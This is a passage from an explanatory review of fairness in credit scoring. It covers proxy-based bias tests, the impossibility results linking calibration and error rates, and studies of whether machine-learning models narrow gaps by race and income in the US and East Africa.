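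VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) explains how the company runs such a test. The company used the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code as a proxy for race and divided scores from 500 to 850 into 17 bands of about 20 points. In each band, it compared the default rates of Black and Hispanic consumers with the rate for everyone, separately for credit cards and first mortgages. It treated a chi-square statistic above 8.844 in any band as a sign of bias. No band exceeded that threshold, though the statistic for Black card holders scoring 741 to 760 came close, at 8.307.

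Those figures are less reassuring than the company's conclusion. The critical value of 8.844 includes a Bonferroni correction for 17 tests, which makes small, widespread gaps hard to detect. For a single test at the 5% level, the critical value would be 3.84. Eight of the 34 statistics for Black consumers exceed 3.84, when chance alone would produce about two.

Adding up the statistics over all the bands better detects a gap that is small in each band but present in many. The totals for Black consumers are 37.0 for cards and 34.8 for mortgages. With 17 bands, chance would produce a total above 33.4 only 1% of the time. The totals for Hispanic consumers, 20.5 and 14.8, are consistent with chance. So even with the proxy, the company's own numbers give some evidence that Black consumers default at a different rate from the average at the same score. The statistics don't show the direction or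 size of the difference, and the paper doesn't report how many people were in each band.

VantageScore also compared people whom conventional models can score with people whom only its newer model can score, such as those with little recent credit activity. No individual band failed the test, but the statistics for the newly scored people add up to 20.6 over eight bands, and a total that high would again occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Too few newly scored people had scores above 660 to test.

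Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result. When they replaced self-reported race with the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes, the gap in default rates mostly disappeared. They conclude that using ZIP codes as a proxy for race is the main reason for the disagreement.

A simplified example shows how that happens. Suppose that 61% of Black people and 47% of other people with a score of 650 fall behind, wherever they live. Half of all the people with that score live in ZIP codes that are 60% Black, and the other half live in ZIP codes that are 10% Black. Then 55.4% of them fall behind in the first kind of ZIP code and 48.4% in the second. An analyst who knew only these rates and each area's racial make-up could average the rates, weighted by the share of each group living in each kind of area. This would give estimates of 54.4% for Black people and 50.6% for others, a gap of about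 4 points instead of the true 14.

The Federal Reserve found a similar effect in average scores. On a scale from 1 to 100, the gap between Black and white people was 28.4 points when the staff used race from Social Security records, but 15.1 points when they used the racial make-up of each person's census block, a much smaller area than a ZIP code. Because a proxy for race can understate a gap this much, results based on individual records deserve more weight.

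*Algorithmic Credit Scoring and FICO's Role* (Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens, 2021) also describes the FICO score as free of prediction bias, in a summary that FICO publishes on its website. That claim seems to conflict with Bakker and colleagues' finding that the gap also appears with their own prediction. FICO scores use the same kind of credit-file data and predict the same outcome, so they would probably have a similar gap.

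### Why mortgage applicants may be different

The evidence on mortgages is mixed. According to Bakker and colleagues, Blattner and Nelson's study uses much better information on race than ZIP codes and finds no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. But two older studies that Bakker's team cites linked mortgages to borrowers' recorded race and found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with similar scores.

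Bakker and colleagues suggest this may be because mortgage lenders look beyond the score. If a loan officer checks income, savings and employment, and refuses applicants whose finances are weaker than their scores indicate, the remaining borrowers from different groups could default at similar rates even though the scores are not calibrated.

The shrinkage formula suggests another explanation. The gap it produces depends on the difference in average scores and the amount of noise, both of which may be smaller among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues report that studies of mortgage applicants and borrowers find Black–white score gaps of 10 to 60 points, well below the 100 points in the table above. Blattner and Nelson's variance estimates imply a reliability of about 0.87 for minority applicants, 0.90 for low-income applicants and 0.98 for the comparison groups.

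With a gap of 60 points and a reliability of 0.9 in both groups, the difference in true risk at the same score would be 6 points. On Ana's scale, that changes the odds of repaying by about 11%, compared with 56% for the parental-income gap. A study could easily miss a difference that small. This reconciliation is tentative because the reliabilities come from a model that probably overstates how much applicants' true risk varies.

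### Parental income and current income

Parental income and current income group people differently, so the 11-point gap at a score of 650 doesn't measure how much more often people with low incomes today default than better-paid people with the same score.

Parental income adds some information about repayment beyond a person's own earnings. Between 2004 and 2008, people with below-median parental income were 27 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind than people with above-median parental income. Bakker and colleagues found a gap of 7 points among those who earned more than $100,000 in each of those years, and 13 points among the 4,100 people who earned more than $300,000 each year. These high earners are unusual, since everyone in the sample was 30 or younger in 2008, and the comparison doesn't hold credit scores constant.

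The evidence on current income is indirect. In the FinRegLab simulation with bank-account records, adding income to a model reduced approvals for lower-income people. That would happen if they defaulted more often than higher-income people with the same score, a pattern that appears for both parental and neighbourhood income.

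## Why can one score not satisfy every fairness criterion?

When two groups repay at different rates, no credit score can satisfy both calibration and balance unless it predicts perfectly, so a better formula would not resolve this conflict for American credit scores.

The conflict extends beyond these two tests. Accuracy-based criteria require a score to mean the same thing in each group (calibration) or to predict equally well in each group (equal AUC). Parity-based criteria require equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups. Balance applies parity to scores instead of decisions.

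### Calibration and balance

The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues takes a few lines. Suppose a share p of a group repays. Let x be the average score of the repayers and y the average score of the defaulters, where a score is a predicted chance of repaying between 0 and 1. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to the number of people who repay, so the average score is p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

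Moving the first term across gives

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

Suppose a score estimates each borrower's probability of repaying. In a group where a share p of borrowers repay, let x be the average score of those who repay and y the average score of those who default. If the score is calibrated within the group, its average equals p, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Unless x is 1, the equation makes y / (1 − x) equal to p / (1 − p), the group's odds of repaying, so two groups with different odds cannot have the same x and y. A score can therefore be both calibrated and balanced across such groups only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

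The three-band example fits the equation. Higher-income applicants have repayment odds of 7 to 1. Their repayers average 89.7, which is 10.3 short of 100, and their defaulters average 72.2, about seven times that shortfall. Lower-income applicants have odds of 2.6 to 1. Their repayers average 77.6, which is 22.4 short of 100, and their defaulters average 59.0, about 2.6 times that shortfall. If the lender raised lower-income scores until both averages matched those of the higher-income group, the overall lower-income average would rise to 84.9. The lender would then expect 849 of the group's 1,000 applicants to repay, but 725 would.

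The criteria do not conflict when groups repay at equal rates, since a lender could at least give everyone the same score. The proof does not depend on where scores come from, so it applies to a loan officer's judgement as well as a model's.

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered combining calibration with balance for just one outcome, but the example suggests this is often unattractive. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone the group average, so higher-income repayers will average at least 87.5 under any calibrated score. Lower-income repayers average 77.6, and the lender can raise that to match only by learning more about lower-income applicants. The lender could equalize the average scores of the two groups' defaulters today, but only by discarding nearly everything it knows about lower-income applicants and scoring almost all of them near 72.5, below the cut-off.

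### Error rates and repayment among the approved

The yes-or-no version of the result grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that people labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that Northpointe's finding made unequal error rates unavoidable.

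In lending terms, let v be the repayment rate among the approved. Approved defaulters make up a share (1 − p) × FPR of the group, where FPR is the false positive rate, and approved repayers make up p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. The first divided by the second is (1 − v) / v, so

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × TPR

In the example, this is 7 × 0.091 × 94.3% = 60% for the higher-income group and 2.64 × 0.143 × 72.4% = 27.3% for the lower-income group. Both match the rates counted directly from the table.

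If two groups have the same repayment rate among approved applicants and the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who are approved), their false positive rates (the share of defaulters who are approved) must be proportional to their odds of repaying. To match the higher-income group's 91.7% repayment rate and 94.3% true positive rate, the lender would have to approve only 22.6% of lower-income defaulters, compared with 60% of higher-income defaulters.

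The COMPAS figures fit the same equation. In an earlier draft, Chouldechova (2016) reported that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score labelled 45% of Black non-reoffenders high-risk, compared with 23% of white non-reoffenders, and missed 28% of Black reoffenders, compared with 48% of white reoffenders. Those numbers imply that 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labelled high-risk reoffended. ProPublica emphasized the unequal error rates and Northpointe emphasized the similar reoffending rates among defendants labelled high-risk, but both were describing the same data.

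The draft also contained the mistaken claim that a calibrated score automatically gives groups equal outcomes among the people on one side of a cut-off. The 2017 version drops this claim because whether the outcomes are equal depends on how each group's scores are spread, as in the three-band example.

Equal approval rates also conflict with equal error rates when groups repay at different rates. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its repayment rate, TPR is the share of repayers approved, and FPR is the share of defaulters approved. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by the gap in their repayment rates times (TPR − FPR). That difference is zero only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which is no better than approving applicants at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a version of this for whole scores.

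### What calibration leaves open

Calibration does not fix v, so a calibrated score can give equal true positive rates at one chosen cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows this with lending data. The most accurate score approved 79.5% of repayers in one group and 66.1% in the other. An adjusted score that was still calibrated approved 72.7% in both and raised the lender's loss by 3%. The false positive rates remained unequal, at 29.9% and 33.9%. Dropping the sensitive features instead raised the loss by 14% and cut the true positive rates to 60.3% and 51.8%.

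The three-band example shows one way to use this freedom. Suppose the lender takes all 300 lower-income people in the top band and 150 from the bottom band and gives them all a score of 80. Of these 450 people, 285 + 75 = 360 repay, which is 80%, so the score is calibrated. All 450 now pass the unchanged cut-off, which raises the group's true positive rate from 72.4% to 82.8%. But the pool mixes people with a 95% chance of repaying and people with a 50% chance. A calibration test would not detect this preference for the lower-income group, just as it would not detect the discrimination hidden by pooling in Corbett-Davies and Goel's zip-code example.

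### FICO scores by race

Hardt and colleagues measured how much the choice of fairness criterion affects a lender's profit. They used the 2003 sample behind the Federal Reserve's report and counted borrowers as defaulting if they were 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A cut-off score of 620, common for prime loans, corresponded to an 18% default rate, so they modelled a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. They then compared five policies across Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people.

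| Policy | How the lender sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | for each race, the score at which 82% of that race repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | one score, at which 82% of everyone repays | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | by race, for equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | by race, for equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | by race, for equal shares approved | 69.8% |

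The race-blind lender earned slightly less than the maximum profit because the scores were not calibrated across races. A lender free to use race would demand a higher score from groups that default more often at the same score. Under either policy, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Requiring equal approval rates across races reversed that gap.

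Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted repayment less accurately for some groups. To equalize both error rates, the lender has to predict repayment for every group as poorly as it does for the group with the least accurate predictions, partly by randomly deciding which applicants with middling scores get loans. This makes it slightly harder for people of every race who would repay to get a loan.

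The exact percentages are specific to this imaginary lender. At the same 620 cut-off, the default rate on a single new loan was only about 2%, and a lender with that rate would have a different break-even point and table.

Benger and Ligett used the same data for Black and white people to study predictive parity. They took scores calibrated for each race and approved everyone more likely than not to repay, which is the rule that gets the most decisions right. Among the approved, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. Among the refused, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. The gap would probably be smaller for a real lender, which would not approve someone with a 51% chance of repaying.

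The method then finds the most accurate rule that equalizes repayment rates across groups, both among approved applicants and among refused ones. Under this rule, 91% of the approved and 23% of the refused in each group would repay, and the share of correct decisions falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. The rates imply that the share of Black people approved would drop by about 15 percentage points, because only a stricter standard would raise the repayment rate among those approved from 79% to 91%. No cut-off could reproduce the rule for White applicants, which would make some decisions at random. The main effect of predictive parity on Black borrowers here would be more refusals, even though the criterion sounds like a protection for them.

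### How much do small tolerances help?

Nobody needs a score to meet the fairness criteria exactly, so it matters how quickly the conflict between them weakens as the requirements loosen. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but its bound is loose. If calibration and balance hold to within 1%, the theorem still allows the groups' repayment rates to differ by up to 10.5 percentage points, however inaccurate the predictions are. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) also gives an approximate version, which is not meant as a tight bound either. *The Pokémon Theorem* improves on both with a limit that grows in direct proportion to the tolerances.

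For a calibrated score, the size of the conflict can be calculated exactly. The two balance gaps are the differences between groups in average score, one among repayers and one among defaulters. Their average, weighted by the lower-income group's shares of repayers and defaulters, equals the difference in repayment rates times 1 − (x − y), where x and y are the average scores of higher-income repayers and defaulters. In the three-band example, this is 15 × 0.825 = 12.4 points. If the lender raised lower-income scores to close both gaps, the scores would overstate that group's repayment rate by the same 12.4 points. The lender could instead accept an average balance gap of 6.2 points and an overstatement of 6.2 points, but could not eliminate both.

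The next table holds the higher-income group fixed and varies the second group's repayment rate. Each column assumes the lender has equalized everything else named in its heading.

| Second group's repayment rate | Gap in false positive rates, if true positive rates and repayment among the approved are equal | Gap in repayment among the approved, if both error rates are equal | Average balance gap, if scores are calibrated |
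|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 11.4 points | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 25.7 points | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 72.5% | 37.4 points | 11.1 points | 12.4 points |

With repayment rates 2.5 points apart, a lender could come close to satisfying both calibration and balance. False positive rates can still differ widely, because they depend on the odds of repaying. If 98% of one group and 96% of another repay, the odds are 49 to 1 and 24 to 1, and the second group's false positive rate must be about half the first's. A lender that counts only defaults on its own new loans could therefore look nearly fair on repayment among the approved and very unfair on false positives.

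Some criteria are easier to combine. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) considers equal error rates together with equal accuracy, meaning the same share of correct decisions in each group. To meet both exactly when repayment rates differ, a lender would have to approve the same share of defaulters as the share of repayers it refuses. If repayment rates differ by d and each measure may differ between groups by up to γ, those two shares can be up to 2γ/d apart. With repayment rates 15 points apart, a tolerance of 5 points allows a difference of up to 67 points, enough for most realistic lending policies. This result does not cover calibration or equal repayment rates among approved borrowers.

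In the general US population, the gaps are too large for small tolerances to help. Bakker and colleagues found a 42-point gap between 30-year-olds from the poorest and richest fifths of families. Applicants for a particular loan may be much more alike.

### The case for a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a lender should make the best risk estimates it can and apply one cut-off to everyone, so that equally risky people get equal treatment. Under any other rule, the lender refuses some applicants while approving others who are more likely to default. On this view, fairness depends on decisions about people close to the cut-off, but error rates also include everyone far from it. A gap in error rates therefore reflects how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

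In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new co-authors prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy that does the most good violates both equal approval rates and equal false positive rates. They think the same criticism applies in spirit when the rates only have to be approximately equal.

The claim about distributions is correct, but only a group's average risk is a fact about its members. The spread of the estimates around that average depends on the lender's data, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. For example, the 400 lower-income people in the bottom band each have a score of 50. Suppose the lender learned from better records that 200 of them have an 80% chance of repaying and the other 200 have a 20% chance. It would approve the first 200, and the group's true positive rate would rise from 72.4% to 94.5%, slightly above the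 higher-income group's 94.3%. The applicants, their repayment rate and the cut-off would be the same, so the whole 22-point gap came from what the lender didn't know.

Blattner and Nelson's model suggests that making scores equally precise across groups would halve the approval gap for minority mortgage applicants but barely change the gap for low-income applicants. If so, a single cut-off is easier to defend for income than for race, though their low-income estimates are shaky.

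Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that lower cut-offs can hurt the people they are meant to help, since a borrower who defaults pays fees and penalties and finds it harder to get credit later. The 2023 version of their paper gives an example from diabetes screening. Testing everyone with at least a 1.5% risk would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Testing 75% of each group would require a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, so doctors would miss some higher-risk Asian patients and test some white patients who don't need it.

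The analogy with lending is imperfect because the 1.5% cut-off reflects the patient's own costs and benefits, while a lender sets its cut-off for profit. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that a bank's best cut-off may differ from society's, and that using different standards for different groups might eventually improve the distribution of wealth.

The best risk estimates may need to include protected traits. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and favour taking sex into account, because women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Applied to credit, the same reasoning would lower Black applicants' scores on average. US law forbids using race this way, and few people who defend a single cut-off in lending are asking for it. In practice they defend the race-blind policy, which kept 99.3% of the maximum profit in the FICO data but was not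 calibrated.

### The case for equal error rates

Defenders of parity argue that an applicant who would have repaid should not be disadvantaged by the record of a group. Hardt and colleagues add that, under a profit-maximizing rule, a lender may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and the burden falls on the group's creditworthy members. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. The criterion also never penalizes accuracy, since a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

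The complaint that applicants are judged by their group's record doesn't literally apply to the lender in the three-band example, which never looks at income. It refuses 200 lower-income people who would have repaid, and also 50 higher-income people with the same score who would have repaid. The complaint does apply to a bank that scores people by zip code or fills in a thin file with the average for the applicant's group. Real scores fall somewhere between these cases, because every score is based on how others with similar files behaved, and some files contain very little information.

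To satisfy equal opportunity by approving 94.3% of lower-income repayers, the lender in the example would have to accept 317 of the 400 lower-income people in the bottom band. About 159 of them would repay and 159 would default, while higher-income applicants with the same score of 50 would still be rejected. Equal opportunity is based only on approvals among people who repay, so it doesn't show whether the extra approvals are worthwhile. That depends on how much a loan helps and how much a default hurts.

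The incentive argument is plausible where better data exist. But Zhao and Cochran's bank records raised the AUC for lower-income borrowers by only about 0.005, so a lender under pressure to improve might find little data worth buying. The lender could also meet the criterion without better data, by pooling safe and risky applicants.

Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds in which scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score combines a person's financial activity with something like the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the person's group. In the other, the score is simply wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object to the first score more than to the second. Yet both scores are calibrated and both violate equalized odds by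 the same amount, so neither criterion distinguishes them. An auditor with data only on scores, groups and outcomes can't tell which world the lender is in, and would have to find out what went into the score and why it predicts repayment.

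## Do machine-learning models narrow the gaps?

Machine-learning models usually predict default more accurately than older credit scores for every group, but researchers disagree about who benefits most. One well-known US study finds that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers are less likely to gain than other borrowers, while another finds that young, low-income and minority consumers gain more than everyone else. Much of the difference in the findings on race disappears when the comparison covers only people with mortgages.

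### Mortgage borrowers

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably unequal?*, studied about nine million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a borrower who fell 90 days behind within three years as defaulting. They compared logistic regression with tree-based models, chiefly a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each use a random part of the data. They could compare groups without a proxy for race because mortgage records include it.

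The newer models predicted default more accurately for every racial group. Fuster and colleagues counted a borrower as gaining if the new model gave them a lower chance of default than the old one. By this measure, about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers gained, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. More than half of all borrowers can gain even if average predicted risk stays the same, because many small decreases can offset a few large increases.

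"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" gives two possible reasons for the unequal gains. A flexible model can capture patterns that logistic regression misses, or it can infer a borrower's race from other information in the file, which the paper calls triangulation.

A model's greater flexibility can by itself widen a gap between groups. Suppose default depends only on the share of their card limits that borrowers use, and a lender has 800 borrowers from one group and 200 from another. The lender's old model can only fit a straight line to the default rates, while its new one can match them exactly.

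| Use of card limits | Actual default rate | Old model | New model | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 1% | 4% | 230 people | 20 people |
| Medium | 6% | 9% | 6% | 440 people | 60 people |
| High | 20% | 17% | 20% | 130 people | 120 people |

Only medium users gain, and they make up 55% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one. The gap between the groups' average predicted default rates grows from 5.0 to 6.5 percentage points, even though every prediction is now correct and the model does not use race.

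Triangulation, by contrast, sorts people roughly by group without any record of which group they belong to. Suppose two groups have 200 people each, and 10% of one group and 20% of the other default, regardless of what is in their files. Half of each group have a store card, and half have a car loan. In the group that defaults more, 80% of people have exactly one of the two, while in the other group 80% have both or neither. Neither fact predicts default on its own, so a regression that adds up a weight for each fact gives everyone a 15% risk. A tree model that uses the two facts together gives 18% to people with exactly one and 12% to everyone else, because most people with exactly one are in the group that defaults more.

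To separate the two effects, Fuster and colleagues also fitted models that included race. The improvement from adding race to logistic regression shows roughly how much a lender could gain by knowing it, and any further improvement from using a more flexible model suggests an effect of flexibility. They attribute the larger disparities mainly to flexibility. In their simple model of a competitive mortgage market, machine learning also increased differences in interest rates, both between and within racial groups.

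A borrower who loses under the new model may have had too favorable a score before, as the high users in the example did, so the larger disparity doesn't show that the new model makes more mistakes about minority borrowers. The results also cover only people whom lenders had already approved, and they compare races rather than income groups.

### A national sample

Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* compares a machine-learning model with a widely used commercial score, using Experian credit files for a random national sample of one million households. The model combines gradient-boosted trees with a neural network and uses 79 facts from each credit file. Albanesi and Vamossy fitted it to one quarter's files and tested it on files from eight quarters later. Their predictions run from 2006 to 2016.

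The low-income group included people whose estimated income in the credit data was in the bottom fifth. The analysis by race used ZIP codes where Black and Hispanic people together make up more than half of residents.

| AUC | Credit score: group | Credit score: others | Gap | New model: group | New model: others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.735 | 0.867 | 0.132 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.053 |
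| Mostly minority ZIP codes | 0.802 | 0.864 | 0.062 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.029 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.032 |

The new model was more accurate for everyone, and the accuracy gap between low-income people and the rest shrank by about 60%. It still ranked people in each disadvantaged group less accurately than other people.

To see how better ranking could affect individuals, Albanesi and Vamossy sorted people into the industry's five risk bands by credit score and by the new model, keeping each band the same size under both methods. The two methods put 41% of consumers in different bands. Of those with Subprime scores, from 500 to 600, the new model put 22% in the next band up, Near Prime. About 17% of these people later defaulted, compared with 48% of those whom both methods classed as Subprime, so the moves between bands reflect real differences in risk.

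Part of the improvement may come from the weight the model gives each part of a credit file. Amounts owed account for 49% of the variation in its rankings, compared with 30% for the commercial score. Length of credit history accounts for 8% instead of 15%, and new credit for 5% instead of 10%. Young and low-income people often have short histories and apply for credit often, so they benefit when these factors matter less. The comparison is loose, however, because Albanesi and Vamossy calculated the model's shares but took the commercial score's shares from what scoring companies tell consumers.

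They also tested how much thin files hurt accuracy. Their definition of a thin file includes any with less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of credit, and 93% of low-income people had one, compared with 39% of others. They then recalculated each group's AUC as if it had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else. This raised the commercial score's AUC by 0.019 for people in mostly minority ZIP codes and by 0.040 for people under 30. The new model's AUC rose by only 0.004 and 0.014 for the same groups, which suggests it handles thin files better.

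### Who moves up the ranking

Albanesi and Vamossy measured gains by percentile rank, where one percentile is worth about 5.5 points of credit score. They also matched some files to mortgage records that include borrowers' race. The approximate average changes, which follow from their regression estimates, differ sharply between the two samples:

| Change in rank under the new model | Low-income | Others | Minority | Others |
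|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sample | +3.6 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Matched to mortgage records | −2.8 | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.2 |

In the mortgage sample, almost every group moves down under the new model, because having a mortgage helps a borrower less than it does under the credit score. Low-income borrowers fall less than others, so their relative position still improves. Minority borrowers fall about one percentile further than others, which matches the direction of the result from Fuster and colleagues.

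Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that minority mortgage holders are an unusually select group because of the history of redlining (refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods) and housing discrimination. Their other results suggest that the starting score also matters. People with scores of 660 or below rose by about 3 percentiles on average. People with higher scores fell by about 2, and the low-income, young and minority people among them did not gain on average. The measure of race also changes, from the racial make-up of a ZIP code to each borrower's recorded race, which could explain part of the reversal.

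Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the rise in low-income people's ranks to better separation of those who default from those who don't, but their estimates only partly support this. Low-income people who kept up with their debts rose by about 6 percentiles, while those who later defaulted fell by less than 1. Higher-income defaulters fell by about 6. The new model therefore also moved low-income people up as a group, including many who went on to default. The paper describes low-income defaulters as losing 7 percentiles, but that is roughly the difference between their change and that of low-income repayers, not their own change from the credit score.

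### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Fuster and colleagues | *Credit Scores* |
|---|---|---|
| People | mortgage borrowers | adults with credit files |
| Older model | logistic regression fitted to the same loans | commercial credit score |
| Newer model | tree-based models | neural network and boosted trees |
| Race | recorded for each borrower | make-up of ZIP code, or recorded for mortgage holders |
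| What counts as a gain | lower predicted chance of default | higher rank, or higher AUC |

An improvement over a commercial credit score combines the effect of machine learning with the effect of newer, better-matched data, because the score's designers used different data from an earlier period that they don't disclose. Albanesi and Vamossy note that scoring companies may also limit their models to make them easier to explain. Fuster and colleagues isolated the effect of the method by fitting the old and new models to the same loans.

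How much of the gap a new model closes also depends on who is in the sample. Moving to XGBoost closed only about a tenth of the AUC gap for low-income people among Blattner and Nelson's mortgage applicants and among Zhao and Cochran's people with new accounts. Separate models barely helped for the mortgage applicants. In the national sample, the new model closed about 60% of the gap.

One likely reason is that the national sample includes people already behind on their debts, about 36% of its low-income members and 13% of others. If the commercial score's designers left out people in default, as is usual, a model fitted to everyone would have a built-in advantage, especially for low-income people. That advantage would be more useful for managing existing accounts than for choosing among new applicants.

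A group can gain in one sense and lose in another. In the card-limit example, the smaller group gets more accurate predictions but also a higher average predicted risk. Percentile rank is relative, so one person can move up only if someone else moves down. Neither study shows that more low-income people would get loans. Albanesi and Vamossy report that 38% of Subprime consumers have a credit card, compared with 80% of Prime consumers, but they don't model how lenders would change their terms after adopting a new score. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, the full-file XGBoost model raised approvals of lower-income people only slightly.

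Across these studies, machine learning improves accuracy for low-income people and narrows the accuracy gap somewhat. The narrowing appears to be small for new applicants. The evidence that it helps minority borrowers more than others is weaker, because their advantage in the national sample is under one percentile and reverses among mortgage holders.

### Why leaving race out is not enough

Lenders' models do not use race, and lenders often cite this first when accused of discrimination. Gillis (2022), a law professor, argues in *The Input Fallacy* that this defence fails for algorithms. Large datasets contain so many correlations that a flexible model may use race indirectly even when race is not an input. Removing the obvious proxies may not help either. In the example with store cards and car loans, neither fact alone is related to group membership, so an auditor who checked them separately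 would allow both, but the tree model could still combine them to separate the groups.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023) simulates how a lender might set prices. It uses mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which record race alongside details such as income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Gillis fitted a prediction function to 2,000 past customers and examined its predictions for 2,000 new ones. The simulation shows that restricting inputs can leave price disparities in place. But the default rates are simulated, so the size of any disparity depends on how Gillis generated them.

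Gillis also finds that including protected traits can reduce disparities. This can happen if the same fact predicts default differently in different groups. Suppose that among 800 majority borrowers, 20% of the 200 with short credit histories default, compared with 5% of the 600 with long ones. Among 200 minority borrowers, 150 have short histories, and 8% default whatever the length of their history. A model without race pools the groups and predicts a 14.9% risk for everyone with a short history. Its average predicted risk is 12.5% for minority borrowers and 7.6% for majority borrowers. With race included, the averages are 8% and 8.75%, which are the true rates.

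Whether including race in a model would help minority borrowers depends on the data. In general US credit files it seems to hurt them, since Bakker and colleagues estimate that it would widen the gap in average scores. Gillis's result shows that a race-blind model isn't always the fairer one, but it isn't a reason to expect that adding race would close the gaps in current scores.

Mortgage lenders commonly run applications through automated underwriting systems from government-backed companies. These systems don't use race, but Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that they are less likely to approve minority applicants than white ones. Minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. These and other recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving a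 difference of 1 to 2 percentage points. The underwriting data suggest that risk factors the researchers couldn't see explain at least some of the rest.

Automation can treat similar applicants more equally than people do. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical white borrowers and finds gaps in access to loans even when they use the same bank and loan officer. Where lenders use automated underwriting, the gaps in access are smaller but the gaps in cost are slightly larger. Automation may not be the cause, because lenders that automate may differ in other ways.

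### Thin files in East Africa

Most of this research uses American credit files, but many people in other countries have no credit file. In August 2026, Kanziga and colleagues tested models on a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They compared logistic regression, XGBoost and a hybrid in which boosted trees correct the errors of a logistic regression. The models used ten inputs, including age, education, type of job and access to a mobile phone.

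In the study, people counted as having a thin file if they scored low on an index of education, phone access and formal employment. They made up a third of the test sample.

| AUC | Everyone | Thin-file group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.856 |
| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 |

The flexible models helped the thin-file group most, just as the new model in the US national sample helped people with low incomes most. But the models predicted bank-account ownership, not repayment. The estimates are also imprecise, because only 2.4% of the 1,559 people in the thin-file group, or about 37 people, had an account. The 95% interval for logistic regression (0.700 to 0.852) overlaps with the one for XGBoost (0.785 to 0.923).

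In their subgroup audit, Kanziga and colleagues examined whose predictions would be hardest to explain. For each person, they calculated the share of the hybrid's prediction that came from the logistic regression, whose weights an auditor can read. They called a prediction "ML-driven" if that share was below 70%.

| Group | Share with ML-driven predictions | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
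| Rural | 66.4% | Urban | 48.2% |
| Primary education or less | 68.3% | Secondary or more | 35.9% |
| Uganda | 70.2% | Kenya | 48.4% |
| Women | 59.4% | Men | 59.5% |

If a lender used such a model, rural and less educated applicants would more often receive decisions that were hard to explain. An audit of approval rates alone would miss this. Part of the pattern probably comes from the formula, though. When the logistic regression gives a person a low predicted probability, its share for that person is low even after a modest correction, and rural and less educated people are less likely to have bank accounts.

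The model was also 0.31 times as likely to predict a bank account for rural people as for urban people, and 0.025 times as likely for people with primary education or less as for those with more. Kanziga and colleagues attribute most of these differences to existing inequality in access to banks. They write that every trait except gender fails the four-fifths rule, but gender fails it too, since they report a ratio of 0.43 for women relative to men.

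The data can't show whether the hybrid would make more lending mistakes about these groups. Account ownership depends partly on whether a bank has a branch nearby, and that is weak evidence of a person's willingness or ability to repay. Kanziga and colleagues also tested the models on actual defaults among 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. The AUC was 0.719 for logistic regression, 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.776 for the hybrid, but they did not compare demographic groups in that data.

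### Language models as underwriters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a different problem. Designers can leave race off a credit-scoring model's fixed list of inputs, but a language model processes text and may respond to a name or an address. Its training data also include a vast amount of writing about race and money.

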